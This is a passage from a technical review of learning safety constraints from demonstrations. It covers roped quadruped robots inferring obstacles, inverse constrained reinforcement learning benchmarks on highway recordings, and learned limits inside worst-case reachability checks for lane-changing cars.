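For the hardware test, the researchers joined two dog-sized Unitree Go2 quadrupeds with a rope and tracked their positions with motion-capture cameras. The rear robot had the obstacles' positions, and the front robot had to infer them. In one layout, a round object stood in their way. In the other, they had to pass through a gap between two walls, whose ends the researchers represented as discs. In both layouts, the front robot inferred the obstacles' positions before reaching them, and the pair kept formation and arrived at the goal.

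The test shows that the calculation is fast enough for real robots and works despite the differences between a walking robot and its simplified model. It doesn't show that the robots can manage without communication, because the front robot received the rear robot's filtered action directly. A link that can send an action at every step could send an obstacle's two coordinates instead. *ADMM-Based Distributed MPC with Control Barrier Functions for Safe Multi-Robot Quadrupedal Locomotion* (Zeng et al., 2026) uses explicit communication between two robots of the same model, which exchange messages to plan under barrier constraints.

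Without a link, the front robot would have to estimate its partner's acceleration from changes in position, which amplifies noise. If each measured position has an independent error of about 1 centimetre and the time steps are 0.1 seconds, the estimated acceleration has an error of about 2.4 metres per second squared. Longer steps or smoothing would reduce the error but delay the warning.

### What the observer has to know beforehand

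The observer also has to know the partner's radius and decay rate. The next table shows what happens in the example on the line when the observer assumes the wrong values. The true obstacle extends from −1 to 1.

| Assumed radius | Assumed decay rate | Inferred centre | Inferred near edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 (both correct) | 0 | −1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.80 | −1.20 |
| 1 | 0.8 | −0.96 | −1.96 |
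| 1 | 0.25 | 2.88 | 1.88 |

In the last row, which is the dangerous case, the observer assumes its partner is very cautious and infers from an early slowdown that the obstacle is far away. It would then plan a path straight through the real obstacle. An engineer who programs both robots can give them the same values, but no one can do this for a stranger's car.

Knowing the nominal action is a harder requirement to meet, even within a team. A partner that expects the wrong action may infer an obstacle that doesn't exist, or put a real one in the wrong place. Suppose that, in the plane, the robot intended to reach (−1, 0) but its partner expected (−1, 0.5). Without a rope, the partner would place the obstacle at (−0.24, 0.81), about 0.84 metres from its true position.

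Nguyen and colleagues obtain the nominal actions by having the robots solve a game with a shared goal and no obstacles. A robot can predict its partner's nominal action only if it knows the partner's costs and both arrive at the same equilibrium. *Effective Game-Theoretic Motion Planning via Nested Search* (2025) gives reason to doubt that they always will. In its simulations, each robot solved the game separately and chose the equilibrium that was best for itself. The robots collided in almost all scenarios, even though they observed one another and re-solved the game at every step. Robots with a shared goal have less reason to choose different equilibria, but wherever their solutions differ, the observer will treat the difference as a correction.

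The observer must also know its partner's dynamics. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* lists inverse safety filtering among the methods with this limitation.

*Communication-Free Obstacle Localization from Aggregate Wrench Measurements in Leader-Follower Cooperative Transport* (Kashiri, Mohan and Yazıcıoğlu, 2026) removes the need to observe each partner's action. Several followers grip a rigid load, and the leader measures only their combined force and torque. In the plane, this measurement consists of three numbers, regardless of how many followers there are. Each follower resists motion towards a nearby obstacle, and the resistance increases as it gets closer or approaches faster. Otherwise, the follower applies only its normal carrying force.

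The leader tests the load with small movements out and back in different directions, by 2.3 millimetres in one example. The resistance changes form abruptly at any direction where a follower starts or stops resisting. That change reveals the obstacle's direction and distance. The torque shows which follower reacted, because each one grips the load at a different place.

Kashiri and colleagues prove that three independent test movements on each side of such a change are enough to locate the obstacle exactly. The result holds if no two obstacles lie in parallel or opposite directions from the followers that detect them and no other follower has the same lever arm. So far they have tested the method only in simulation. The leader still has to know the formula that determines how the followers resist, as it did in 2021.

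## Highway recordings: learning constraints by inverse constrained reinforcement learning

Each roped robot had its partner's radius, decay rate and intended action. An observer of highway traffic has none of these, and no equations for how the surrounding drivers will move. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning works with a simulator and a reward instead, where the reward is the negative of the cost in earlier sections. It can also represent the constraint as a neural network, so nobody has to choose beforehand what form the rule takes, such as a minimum distance or a box.

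Reinforcement learning trains a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent acts in the simulator, and the algorithm raises the probability of actions that led to more reward. Constrained reinforcement learning also limits how often the policy may break a given constraint, and inverse constrained reinforcement learning infers that constraint from demonstrations. Researchers usually treat the reward as known, as they do the cost in most of the earlier methods.

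### Forbidding what nobody does

The method assumes that demonstrators are noisily optimal, meaning that they prefer more reward but don't always get the most they could. In the maximum-entropy model, a trajectory's probability grows exponentially with its reward:

P(τ) = φ(τ) · exp(r(τ)) / Z.

Here r(τ) is the total reward of trajectory τ, and φ(τ) is 1 if the constraint allows the trajectory and 0 if it doesn't. Z is the sum of φ(τ) · exp(r(τ)) over all possible trajectories, so that the probabilities add up to 1. The observer chooses φ to make the recorded trajectories as probable as possible.

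Suppose drivers can stop 1, 2, 3 or 4 metres behind a parked car, and each metre closer to it adds 1 unit of reward. Seven of ten recorded drivers stop at 3 metres and the other three stop at 4.

| Gap | Reward | Probability with no constraint | With 1 m forbidden | With 1 m and 2 m forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 3 | 64% | 0 | 0 |
| 2 m | 2 | 24% | 67% | 0 |
| 3 m | 1 | 9% | 24% | 73% |
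| 4 m | 0 | 3% | 9% | 27% |

Without a constraint, the model predicts that most drivers will stop at 1 metre, but none did. Forbidding that gap makes each recorded stop 2.8 times as probable. Forbidding 2 metres instead would make it only 1.3 times as probable, so a search that adds one constraint at a time forbids 1 metre first and then 2 metres. It can't forbid 3 metres, because that would make seven recordings impossible. The three drivers who left an extra metre fit the model, which predicts about that many. The KKT conditions could account for them only with some stationarity error.

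Forbidding a behaviour that appears in no recording always raises the likelihood of the recordings, because it makes Z smaller. If drivers could also stop 12 metres back, for a reward of −8, forbidding that gap would make each recorded stop about 0.01 percent more probable, even though stopping there is safe. The search therefore ends when adding a constraint improves the likelihood by less than a threshold. The goal is to find the smallest set of constraints that explains the data.

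According to *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2022), Scobee and Sastry introduced this search for discrete states, and Malik and colleagues extended it to continuous states and actions in 2021. *How To Not Drive* (2021) adapted the search to traffic. It uses a model to estimate how closely a state and action resemble the demonstrations, and finds candidate constraints by sampling instead of counting visits to every state.

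### The training loop

A car has too many possible trajectories for anyone to calculate Z by listing them. Malik and colleagues' approach uses a neural network that gives each pair of state and action a value φ(s, a) between 0 and 1, where 0 means forbidden. The product of these values over all the steps is φ(τ). Training then alternates between the policy and the constraint:

1. Train a policy to collect as much reward as it can under the current constraint.
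2. Run the policy in the simulator and record its trajectories.
3. Raise φ for the pairs that are more common in the demonstrations, and lower it for those that are more common in the policy's trajectories.
4. Repeat until the policy behaves like the demonstrators.

Step 3 follows the gradient of the log-likelihood. For N demonstrations, this is

(sum of ∇log φ(τ) over the demonstrations) − N · (average of ∇log φ(τ) over the policy's trajectories).

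In the parked-car example, the unconstrained policy stops at 1 metre in 64 percent of its runs, but the recorded drivers never do, so the update lowers φ there. Once φ is near zero at 1 and 2 metres, the policy stops at 3 metres 73 percent of the time, against 70 percent in the recordings, and little is left to correct. Like the sampled lower-cost paths in Chou and colleagues' 2018 algorithm, the policy shows what an agent would do if the rule allowed it.

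Multiplying the values can give a long trajectory a low score even when every value is high. A hundred steps at 0.99 each give a product of only 0.37, and a single step near 0 brings the whole product near 0. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, argue that this can make an agent too conservative. They also describe the opposite problem, in which an agent accepts a step with φ near 0.5 because the reward is high. Their algorithm scores each action by the reward and safety expected to follow, so an agent in an unfamiliar state can still raise its score by returning to a familiar one. It produces a policy and doesn't try to recover the constraint, so an engineer couldn't use it to check another planner's motion.

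### The highD benchmark

Liu and colleagues built a driving test on highD, a dataset of vehicle trajectories recorded by drone above German highways. They cut the recordings into 3,041 scenarios of fewer than 1,000 time steps. The simulator picks a scenario at random, and the policy controls one of its cars using 76 numbers that describe the car and its surroundings. The car has to reach its destination in time without leaving the road or hitting anything. The other cars repeat their recorded motion.

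The benchmark has two versions, each with one constraint. In one, the car must not exceed 40 metres per second (144 kilometres per hour), and in the other, it must stay at least 20 metres from other vehicles. The researchers imposed these constraints so that they could score the methods against a known answer, since the drivers' own rule is unknown.

The demonstrations come from a simulated driver, not the filmed ones. The researchers gave it the constraint and trained it using PPO-Lagrange, which subtracts a penalty for violations from the reward and adjusts the penalty's weight until the driver satisfies the constraint. This weight is a multiplier, like λ in the KKT conditions. They then recorded the trained driver's trips and excluded those that broke the constraint. Human driving supplies only the surrounding traffic, although the paper introduces the task as learning constraints from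 human drivers' trajectories.

They chose the thresholds by trial, so that the constraints would affect the driving without making it impossible. Speed limits of 30 and 35 metres per second failed because many cars were already going faster when their scenario began. At highD's average speed of about 30 metres per second, the usually recommended two-second gap would be 60 metres. But when the required gap was 60 or even 40 metres, drivers that knew the rule often left the road to keep it. The final threshold of 20 metres is two-thirds of a second at that speed. The benchmark therefore tests whether a method can recover the threshold from the data, and the threshold is not a recommendation for safe driving.

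The researchers compared four methods. GACL adds the logarithm of φ to the reward, so a forbidden action carries a very large penalty. BC2L trains a classifier to tell demonstrations from the policy's trajectories and uses the classifier as the constraint. MECL is the maximum-entropy loop described above, and VICRL is the researchers' extension of it. In the table, the reward is the average amount a policy collected before breaking the constraint, and the violation rate is the share of runs in which the policy broke the constraint.

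| Method | Reward, speed limit | Violations, speed limit | Reward, distance | Violations, distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GACL | −19.1 | 14% | −17.0 | 19% |
| BC2L | −0.3 | 33% | 3.8 | 33% |
| MECL | 1.0 | 31% | 2.2 | 41% |
| VICRL | −0.9 | 24% | 4.6 | 31% |

GACL broke the constraints least often, but its cars left the road far more often than those of the other methods. VICRL violated the constraints less often than MECL in both tests. The rewards of the last three methods have standard deviations of 10 to 12, much larger than the differences between their rewards. Liu and colleagues also report that the methods failed to prevent collisions, especially under the distance constraint. When they imposed both constraints together, the rewards fell considerably and the violation rates hardly changed.

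These are poor results for a safety rule, since even VICRL came too close to another car in nearly a third of its runs. It's hard to tell how much of this comes from a wrong constraint and how much from a badly trained policy, because the scores measure only the policy's behavior. A method can also learn a good policy with a wrong constraint. On the benchmark's 7-by-7 grid maps, most methods produced policies that closely matched the expert's, but their constraint maps differed considerably from the true ones, usually by forbidding too much.

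Real drivers also break their own rules. The researchers imitated this with a simulated running robot by letting some of its demonstrations cross the forbidden line. The trained policies violated the constraint more often as the share of such demonstrations grew. MECL performed best, but its performance also fell sharply when 80 percent of the demonstrations contained a violation.

The loop is also slow. Each highway run took 10 to 12 hours, because every change to the constraint requires training the policy further.

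### A distribution over constraints

MECL returns a single φ for each state and action, without indicating how strongly the data support it. VICRL, short for variational inverse constrained reinforcement learning, returns a probability distribution over φ. Its network outputs two positive numbers, α and β, which define a Beta distribution between 0 and 1. The mean is α/(α + β), and the distribution becomes narrower as α + β grows. Beta(9, 1) and Beta(90, 10) both have a mean of 0.9, but their standard deviations are 0.09 and 0.03, so the second represents a more certain estimate of φ.

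Training maximises

(expected log-likelihood of the demonstrations) − (divergence of the learned distribution from a prior).

The prior is a Beta distribution that the researchers choose. The divergence term keeps the network close to the prior unless moving away makes the demonstrations noticeably more probable. It also replaces the threshold as the limit on how much the method forbids. The researchers require the policy to satisfy every constraint they sample from the distribution, which makes it more cautious. They attribute VICRL's generally lower violation rates to this caution. In one robot task, VICRL's policy never crossed the forbidden line, while MECL's did in 40 percent of runs.

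VICRL's distribution resembles the consistent parameter set, but it carries no guarantee, because a Beta distribution can be narrow around a wrong value. VICRL also gives each state-action pair its own distribution. If the minimum distance is either 20 or 30 metres, gaps of 22 and 25 metres must be both allowed or both forbidden, but independent draws from two Beta distributions can allow 22 metres and forbid 25.

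Subramanian, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, argue that practitioners want to know how confident they can be in an estimated constraint before they use it. The kind of constraint matters too. Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations*, recover soft constraints, which an agent satisfies on average over many runs, and apply their method to real highway scenarios. Such a constraint protects only weakly against collisions. If drivers may spend an average of one second per trip within 20 metres of another vehicle, a trip with ten such seconds is acceptable as long as nine others have none.

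### Traffic that does not react

Replaying recorded traffic gives the simulator realistic speeds and gaps with little effort and without a model of how people drive. However, the other cars do not respond to the car under test. Suppose the test car and a car 30 metres behind it are both travelling at 30 metres per second, and the test car slows to 25 metres per second. A real driver behind would slow down too, but the replayed car keeps its speed, so it comes within 20 metres after 2 seconds and hits the test car after 6.

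This distorts the violation and collision rates, since the simulator can count a crash against the test car that a real driver would have prevented. It may also explain part of the trouble with 60-metre gaps, because no replayed driver makes room. There is also an error in the other direction, because the replayed drivers were reacting to whoever originally drove the test car. They may brake for a car that is no longer there, or leave a gap for a lane change that the policy never makes.

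The learned constraint can contain the same mistake. The simulated demonstrators trained in replayed traffic, where slowing down in front of another car is dangerous, so they had reason to avoid it. An observer may then conclude that braking in front of a close follower is forbidden, but a driver who obeyed that rule on a real road could hit something ahead.

Liu and colleagues describe the environment as stochastic because drivers act differently in the same situation and the simulator picks scenarios at random. The traffic therefore varies from run to run, but within a run the other vehicles don't react to the policy's actions.

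A minimum distance is a coupled constraint, but only one of the two cars in this simulator can act on it, so the observer can't learn how the other car would respond to the test car. Replay is least harmful when the test car hardly affects other cars, as in steady driving in light traffic, and most harmful during merges and lane changes.

### Several experts and several observers

Liu and Zhu (2022), in *Distributed Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Multi-agent Systems*, learn from agents that do react by modeling the demonstrators as players in a constrained Markov game. All of them act at each step, and each one's reward and constraint can depend on the state and actions of the whole group, so the model can express a minimum distance between agents. The method learns both the reward and the constraint, each as a weighted sum of features that the researchers choose in advance.

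The learning is distributed among several observers. Each has some of the recordings and doesn't want to share them, perhaps for privacy. In an inner loop, the observers fit the reward and policy to the current constraint, and in an outer loop they update the constraint. They exchange only estimates and gradients, which they average and then correct using their own recordings.

Liu and Zhu prove that the observers end up with the same estimates and that these approach a stationary point of the likelihood, where its slope is zero. They don't prove that the estimate is the true constraint or that the resulting policy is safe. The observer who was stuck at d = 1 behind the parked car had also reached a point with zero slope. Convergence can also be slow. The bound on the remaining slope is inversely proportional to the square root of the logarithm of the number of inner steps, so halving the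 bound reached after 100 steps takes 100 million steps.

The simulation results were better than the theorem guarantees. Three agents crossed a 9-by-9 grid while avoiding obstacles and one another, a problem with more than 387 million combinations of state and action. Four observers, with 10, 20, 30 and 40 recordings, all found 82 percent of the true constraints and no false ones. Their policies broke a constraint in 1 to 2 percent of runs. Scobee and Sastry's greedy search, given all 100 recordings and the true reward, missed 24 percent of the constraints, and 18 percent of those it found were false. Liu and Zhu explain that the missed constraints forbid actions the agents would rarely take anyway. In a second test, people steered two simulated drones past each other to opposite doors, and the learned policies succeeded 97 percent of the time.

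A year later, *Learning Multi-agent Behaviors from Distributed and Streaming Demonstrations* (Liu and Zhu, 2023), by the same researchers, dealt with recordings that arrive one after another. Each observer updates the reward and the constraint once per new recording instead of solving the inner problem first, which made each round about seven times faster. The theory again covers agreement between the observers, and also shows that the total expected violation grows more slowly than the number of rounds. If the total grows like the number of rounds to the power 0.75, for example, the average violation per round falls to a tenth of its initial value after 10,000 rounds. Violations can still occur in the early rounds. With two patrolling agents on a grid, the method missed two constraints and added three false ones, and after 40 recordings its policies still broke a constraint in about 4 percent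 of runs.

Both methods assume that the agents cooperate to maximise the sum of everyone's rewards. That suits drones with a common operator, but a driver who saves a few seconds by forcing another to brake isn't maximising a shared reward. An observer who assumes otherwise must find another explanation for the move. Zhang and colleagues' single-planner baseline failed for the same reason.

### Drivers with different aims

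Drivers also have different goals while obeying the same rules. If every recorded driver is heading for the same exit, the observer can't easily tell whether they avoid a stretch of road because it is forbidden or because it is out of their way. In *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) therefore learn one constraint from several tasks. For example, a kitchen robot shouldn't break a plate whether it is making a sandwich or clearing the table.

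Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, drop the assumption that the observer knows who wanted what. They suppose that there are K types of demonstrator, each with its own reward weights, and one set of forbidden states that applies to them all. The algorithm repeats three steps:

1. For each recording, calculate the probability that each type produced it.
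2. Refit each type's reward weights, counting every recording in proportion to that probability.
3. Among the states that no recording visits, forbid the one that most raises the likelihood of all the recordings together, and continue until the gain is too small.

If a trajectory is four times as probable for a hurried driver as for a cautious one and the two types are equally common, step 1 assigns it 80 percent to the hurried type. Step 3 protects against mistaking a preference for a rule, because the search can't forbid a state that any driver has visited, and a state that only the cautious drivers dislike will probably appear in a hurried driver's recording.

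Driving motivates the method, but the experiments used only small grids, with one type of agent that prefers grass and another that prefers rocks. Water was forbidden to both. On a 5-by-5 grid, the mean squared error of the constraint map was 0.027, which adds up to about two-thirds of a cell over the whole grid. The error was 0.25 for an earlier maximum-likelihood method and 0.36 for Malik and colleagues' method. The algorithm marked the water as forbidden, but it also marked some ordinary cells that neither type had entered.

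Distinguishing the two types accounts for little of this improvement. Over 50 runs with the same mixed recordings, the algorithm had an average error of 0.023 when it allowed for two types and 0.027 when it assumed only one, and the error varied by more than 0.03 from run to run. The improvement more likely comes from learning the reward, since the maximum-likelihood method takes one reward as given for everybody. The user has to choose the number of types in advance, which would be difficult for traffic. Each agent on the grid travels alone, so the shared constraint is a map of forbidden places and doesn't cover distances between agents.

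### Learning from the filmed drivers

Unlike the highD benchmark, *DRIVE* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the filmed drivers themselves as demonstrators. It trains a network on inD, a set of drone recordings of intersections, to assign a penalty ψ to each change from one state to the next. The network takes up to five surrounding vehicles into account and gives changes typical of human drivers a penalty near zero. A planner then looks for a quick route on which ψ never exceeds 0.05. It must also respect hand-set limits, including a gap of 10 metres to the car in front.

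Without retraining, the planned trajectories broke the learned constraint 0.00 percent of the time on highD and on rounD, a set of roundabout recordings. This is the most striking driving result so far, but it only measures compliance with the network's own rule, since the planner keeps ψ below 0.05 and the score counts how often ψ goes above 0.05. On one of the intersection tracks, all four planners in the comparison scored 0.00 percent, so the score doesn't separate them. Violation rates were higher for the hand-set gap, which has a meaning outside the network, at 4.58 percent on highD and 4.70 percent on rounD. These figures aren't comparable with the benchmark's 31 percent, because Geng and colleagues count time steps and the benchmark counts whole runs.

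In the maximum-entropy likelihood, Z depends on the constraint, which is why forbidding tempting actions improves the fit. Geng and colleagues, however, treat the corresponding term as a constant in their published formula. Under that formula alone, the best penalty would be zero everywhere, allowing every action, so the training must rely on something else to prevent this. The paper also lists a single speed limit of 13.9 metres per second, less than half the average speed on highD. If that limit also applied to highD, the planned trips can't have looked much like the recorded ones.

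Another weakness of the loop is that the policy has to try forbidden actions to learn that they are forbidden. This is harmless in a simulator, but a traffic simulator needs a model of the other drivers. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* describes an existing offline method, ICSDICE, which learns from fixed recordings but needs some from policies that may have broken the constraint. The paper's own method needs only safe demonstrations. It uses a learned model of the dynamics to generate nearby trajectories with more reward, which it treats as probably forbidden. It did better than existing offline methods on simulated robots. A traffic version would have to learn how other drivers react, and Geng and colleagues likewise leave interactive traffic to future work.

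## Lane-changing drivers: learned limits on behaviour in a worst-case safety check

A car about to change lanes has to allow for what the driver in the next lane might do. A safety check that leaves out possible swerves may approve a dangerous plan, while one that allows for every physically possible swerve may reject ordinary driving. To avoid both problems, Leung, Veer and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Autonomous Vehicle Safety Concepts from Demonstrations*, used recordings to learn how drivers limit their own behaviour near other cars. The safety check then uses these limits to determine which manoeuvres to expect.

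### A game against a driver who tries to collide

The method uses Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, which treats an encounter between two cars as a game. The ego car, A, whose safety the engineer is checking, tries to avoid a collision, while the other car, B, tries to cause one. Let x be the joint state (the cars' relative position, headings and speeds) and let ℓ(x) be a function that is negative exactly when the cars overlap. The value function V is the lowest value ℓ reaches within a set time if both drivers play as well as they can. A state is unsafe if V is negative, because B can then force a collision. If V is positive, A can avoid a collision for that long, whatever B does.

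The calculation starts at the end of the time window, where V equals ℓ, and works backwards:

∂V/∂t + min{0, max over u_A of min over u_B of ∇V · f(x, u_A, u_B)} = 0.

Here f is the rate of change of the state under the actions u_A and u_B, so ∇V · f is the rate of change of the value. Taking the minimum with zero makes V depend on the closest approach, so a collision still counts if the cars separate afterwards. A chooses its action first, and B responds.

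Engineers solve this equation in advance on a grid of states, and the car looks up the answer while driving. Five numbers describe a pair of cars, so a grid with 30 values for each number has 24.3 million points. A third car adds four more numbers, which multiplies the number of points by 810,000.

Leung, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) showed in *Towards Data-Driven Synthesis of Autonomous Vehicle Safety Concepts* that many existing safety checks are versions of this game and differ mainly in what they assume about the drivers.

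| Check | Ego car | Other car |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case | tries to avoid a collision | tries to cause one |
| Overlap of forward reachable sets | tries to cause a collision | tries to cause one |
| Constant motion | keeps its speed and steering | keeps its speed and steering |
| Braking, as in formal distance rules | brakes | brakes |

A forward reachable set contains every state a car could reach by a given time. If two cars' sets overlap, some pair of manoeuvres leads to a collision, even if no sensible driver would choose either one.

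### Why the next lane looks unsafe

In the standard worst-case game, the other car, B, may do anything it is physically capable of. Suppose the ego car is travelling at 18 metres per second and B is overtaking it in the next lane at 25. B's centre is 7 metres behind the ego car's, and the sideways gap between the cars is 1.8 metres. For a given steering angle, sideways acceleration grows with the square of speed, so if the ego car can reach 4 metres per second squared, B can reach 7.7 with the same steering limit.

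B swerves towards A, and A swerves away as hard as it can. If neither brakes, B accelerates sideways relative to A at 3.7 metres per second squared and covers the 1.8 metres in about a second, just as B draws level. V is therefore negative, so the check marks an ordinary overtaking manoeuvre as unsafe. If B's sideways acceleration were at most 5 metres per second squared and both cars were 5 metres long, their sides would still be 0.3 metres apart when B had passed.

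Leung and colleagues plotted the unsafe region for the same two speeds. Under the worst-case assumption, it was wide enough to include cars travelling alongside in the adjacent lanes.

In 2021, Leung and colleagues limited the other driver's options by hand. Each car could use only 20 percent of its steering range at top speed, and only 20 percent of its acceleration at the lowest speed. They proposed that such limits could eventually be learned from data.

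### Learning how fast drivers approach

The 2022 method fixes the forbidden region in advance. It is an ellipse around the other car, described by

b(x) = (Δx/5.4)² + (Δy/2.4)² − 1,

where Δx and Δy are the distances between the cars along and across the road. The function b is negative inside the ellipse. All drivers avoid the same region, but they differ in how fast they let themselves approach it, and the observer infers this rate. The roped robots had the opposite problem, since they knew the partner's decay rate and had to infer the obstacle.

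Because drivers control acceleration and not speed, the method needs a high-order control barrier function, which applies the barrier condition twice:

ψ₁ = ḃ + α₁(b)

ψ₂ = ψ̇₁ + α₂(ψ₁) ≥ 0.

When ψ₁ is positive, the driver is approaching slowly enough for the distance that remains. The second line, which contains the acceleration, limits how fast ψ₁ may shrink. If b and ψ₁ start at zero or above and the driver always satisfies the second line, the car never enters the ellipse. The observer must learn the increasing functions α₁ and α₂. On the highway data, Leung and colleagues got their best results with linear functions, α(z) = p · z.

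The parked-car example shows what a recording reveals about p. The follower has 5 metres left before reaching the required gap and is moving at 4 metres per second, so b is 5 and ḃ is −4. If both functions have the same slope p and the driver's acceleration is u, then

ψ₁ = 5p − 4

ψ₂ = 5p² − 8p − u.

A recorded driver brakes at 2 metres per second squared in this state, so u is −2. Any p above about 1.29 makes both expressions positive. With p = 10, the limit would allow the driver to accelerate at 420 metres per second squared, so it fits the recording but rules out nothing a car can do. A steep enough α fits every recording in this way, so the program needs a criterion for choosing the tightest limit that fits the data.

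The loss it minimises has five terms:

1. a charge for the amount by which a recorded action violates ψ₂ ≥ 0;
2. a small charge, tanh(ψ₂), when the action satisfies the limit with room to spare;
3. a charge for the amount by which ψ₁ is negative, meaning that the driver is already approaching too fast;
4. a small charge, tanh(ψ₁), when ψ₁ is positive;
5. a small charge for the sum of the squared parameters.

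The function tanh never exceeds 1, so a distant car that is moving away doesn't dominate the fit. In a test with one car and a round obstacle, the weights were 1 for both violations and 0.001 for the other three terms. With those weights, the losses for the recorded driver are as follows.

| p | ψ₁ | ψ₂ | Loss | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −3 | 0.6 | 3.0 | the driver was already too fast |
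| 1 | 1 | −1 | 1.0 | the driver should have braked at 3 |
| 1.3 | 2.5 | 0.05 | 0.004 | the action just fits |
| 10 | 46 | 422 | 0.2 | almost anything fits |

The third term matters here because p = 0.2 satisfies ψ₂ ≥ 0, and only the negative ψ₁ rules it out. The two tanh terms hardly change between p = 2 and p = 10, so the limit stays tight mainly because of the fifth term.

Because the loss is an average, the learned limit may exclude some of the recorded behaviour. Suppose 999 drivers brake at 2 metres per second squared in this state and one doesn't brake at all. Including that driver would take p = 1.6, but the loss is lower at p = 1.29. Averaging makes the fit robust to measurement errors, but the excluded behaviour may have been real.

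In the one-car test, the researchers generated the trajectories from known functions and tried four shapes for α. All except a pure cubic closely reproduced the original behaviour.

With two moving cars, ψ₂ also depends on the other driver's action. The highway recordings came from a traffic-weaving scenario, and the researchers assumed that an observer cannot see the other car's controls. They trained a neural network to predict a distribution over the other driver's action from the last ten time steps, then used the action that made ψ₂ lowest within three standard deviations of the predicted mean. This makes the recorded driver seem to have accepted more risk, so the program fits a looser limit. The safety check must then guard against more manoeuvres, which makes it more cautious.

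### Who chooses first

The learned limit is a coupled constraint, because ψ₂ depends on both drivers' actions. The driver who chooses second has to satisfy it given the first driver's choice, which creates a problem when A chooses first.

Suppose u_A and u_B measure how hard each driver steers away from the other, from −3 (hard towards) to 3 (hard away). The value changes at the rate u_A + 2u_B, and the learned limit requires u_A + u_B ≥ 1. The first driver must leave the second at least one response that satisfies this limit.

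| Game | Ego car | Other car | Rate of change of V |
|---|---|---|---|
| No learned limit | 3 | −3 | −3 |
| Learned limit, ego car first | −2 | 3 | 4 |
| Learned limit, other car first | 3 | −2 | −1 |

When the ego car chooses first, its best move is to steer towards the other car, because the limit then forces the other driver to swerve away. A check based on this game would approve reckless driving on the assumption that other drivers will get out of the way. Leung and colleagues therefore let the other driver choose first. That driver may do anything that still leaves the ego car a way to satisfy the limit, and the ego car must then satisfy it.

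In an ordinary game of this kind, the driver who chooses second has the advantage. The paper proves that with a shared linear constraint, the driver who chooses first has the advantage, so the swap makes the check more cautious. The swap also makes the ego car solely responsible for satisfying the limit, and the researchers leave a fairer division of the avoidance effort to future work.

### What the learned limit changed

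The researchers solved the game over two seconds and compared the result with three other checks on a grid of states.

| Check | Unsafe only in the worst-case check | Unsafe only in this check | Total unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | | | 10.92% |
| Learned limit | 1.30% | 0.15% | 9.77% |
| Both cars brake | 1.52% | 2.52% | 11.92% |
| Constant velocity | 1.49% | 2.79% | 12.22% |

Adding the learned limit to the worst-case check changed about an eighth of the unsafe states to safe. These were mostly at the sides, where the change helps a car driving next to another. The 0.15 percent that changed from safe to unsafe probably did so because the limit also restricts the ego car, which may lose an escape manoeuvre. The braking and constant-velocity checks mark more of these states as unsafe because they assume that the ego car won't steer to avoid a collision.

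These percentages don't measure how often the checks would disagree on a road. Real traffic spends nearly all its time in a small part of the grid, but the grid gives every state the same weight, including states in which a car at highway speed points up to 72 degrees away from the direction of the road.

The second comparison used NGSIM, recordings of real cars on the US 101 highway in Los Angeles. The data contained no collisions, so the researchers expected every state to count as safe.

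| Check | Lowest value | 5th percentile | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | −0.38 | 0.24 | 4.04 |
| Learned limit | −0.37 | 0.23 | 4.17 |
| Both cars brake | 0.13 | 0.65 | 4.52 |
| Constant velocity | −0.01 | 0.55 | 4.21 |

Here the learned limit made almost no difference to the lowest values, which matter most. Its minimum is still negative, so, like the worst-case check, it marked at least one collision-free state as unsafe. At the 5th percentile it was very slightly stricter than the worst-case check. The median rose by 0.13, but states near the median were safe under either check. A negative value isn't necessarily a false alarm, since two drivers can be in danger without colliding. But the real traffic offers little evidence that the learned check would interfere less often, and the researchers didn't test it in a car that was making decisions.

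They also called the grid's size a major limitation and handled heavier traffic by checking one pair of cars at a time. Neural networks have since eased this problem. Kim, Sharpless and colleagues (2025), in *Reachability Barrier Networks*, trained a network to satisfy the Hamilton–Jacobi equation approximately, without a grid, for three cars with nine state variables. In simulation, it wrongly judged a state safe in 0.8 to 2.2 percent of trials, against 28 to 31 percent for a common type of learned barrier function. The researchers then estimated the network's error from 3 million simulated starting states and raised the threshold for "safe" to allow for it. After this change, the network never wrongly judged a state safe in the trials, but it wrongly judged a state unsafe in 7 to 16 percent of them. All three cars cooperated to avoid a collision, so the experiment didn't address what to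 expect from a driver who doesn't cooperate.

### Learning the safe region itself

Lindemann, Robey and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Robust Output Control Barrier Functions from Safe Expert Demonstrations*, learn the whole barrier function from safe demonstrations, instead of fixing an ellipse and learning the rate of approach. They draw a small ball around every recorded state and label a thin layer around the combined region as unsafe. They then search for a smooth function h that is positive at recorded states well inside the region and negative in the layer. The expert's recorded actions must also satisfy the barrier condition, with a margin for errors in the model and the sensors. They tested the method in the CARLA driving simulator, with camera images as input.

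Labelling unvisited states as unsafe is cautious, but it takes a lot of data. The paper proves that h is valid if the samples are dense enough relative to how steeply h changes. For example, if h must be at most −0.1 at the sampled points of the layer and can change by at most 1 per metre, every point of the layer must be within 10 centimetres of a sample. A computer can generate those points, but the recorded states must meet a similar density condition. The ellipse method needs far less data because it has only a few parameters to fit. Leung and colleagues also argue that a barrier function alone is poorly suited to interactive traffic because it doesn't account for uncertainty about what the other driver will do.

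*Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) instead identifies what the expert could have done but didn't, using the dynamics and a controller that can do the task but may be unsafe.

Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) showed in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* that learning a constraint from safe demonstrations generally recovers a larger region than the obstacle. The region also contains every state from which the expert could no longer avoid the obstacle, which is the set where the worst-case value function is negative. An expert who never hits the obstacle also never enters a state from which hitting it is inevitable, so safe demonstrations can't distinguish the obstacle from those states.

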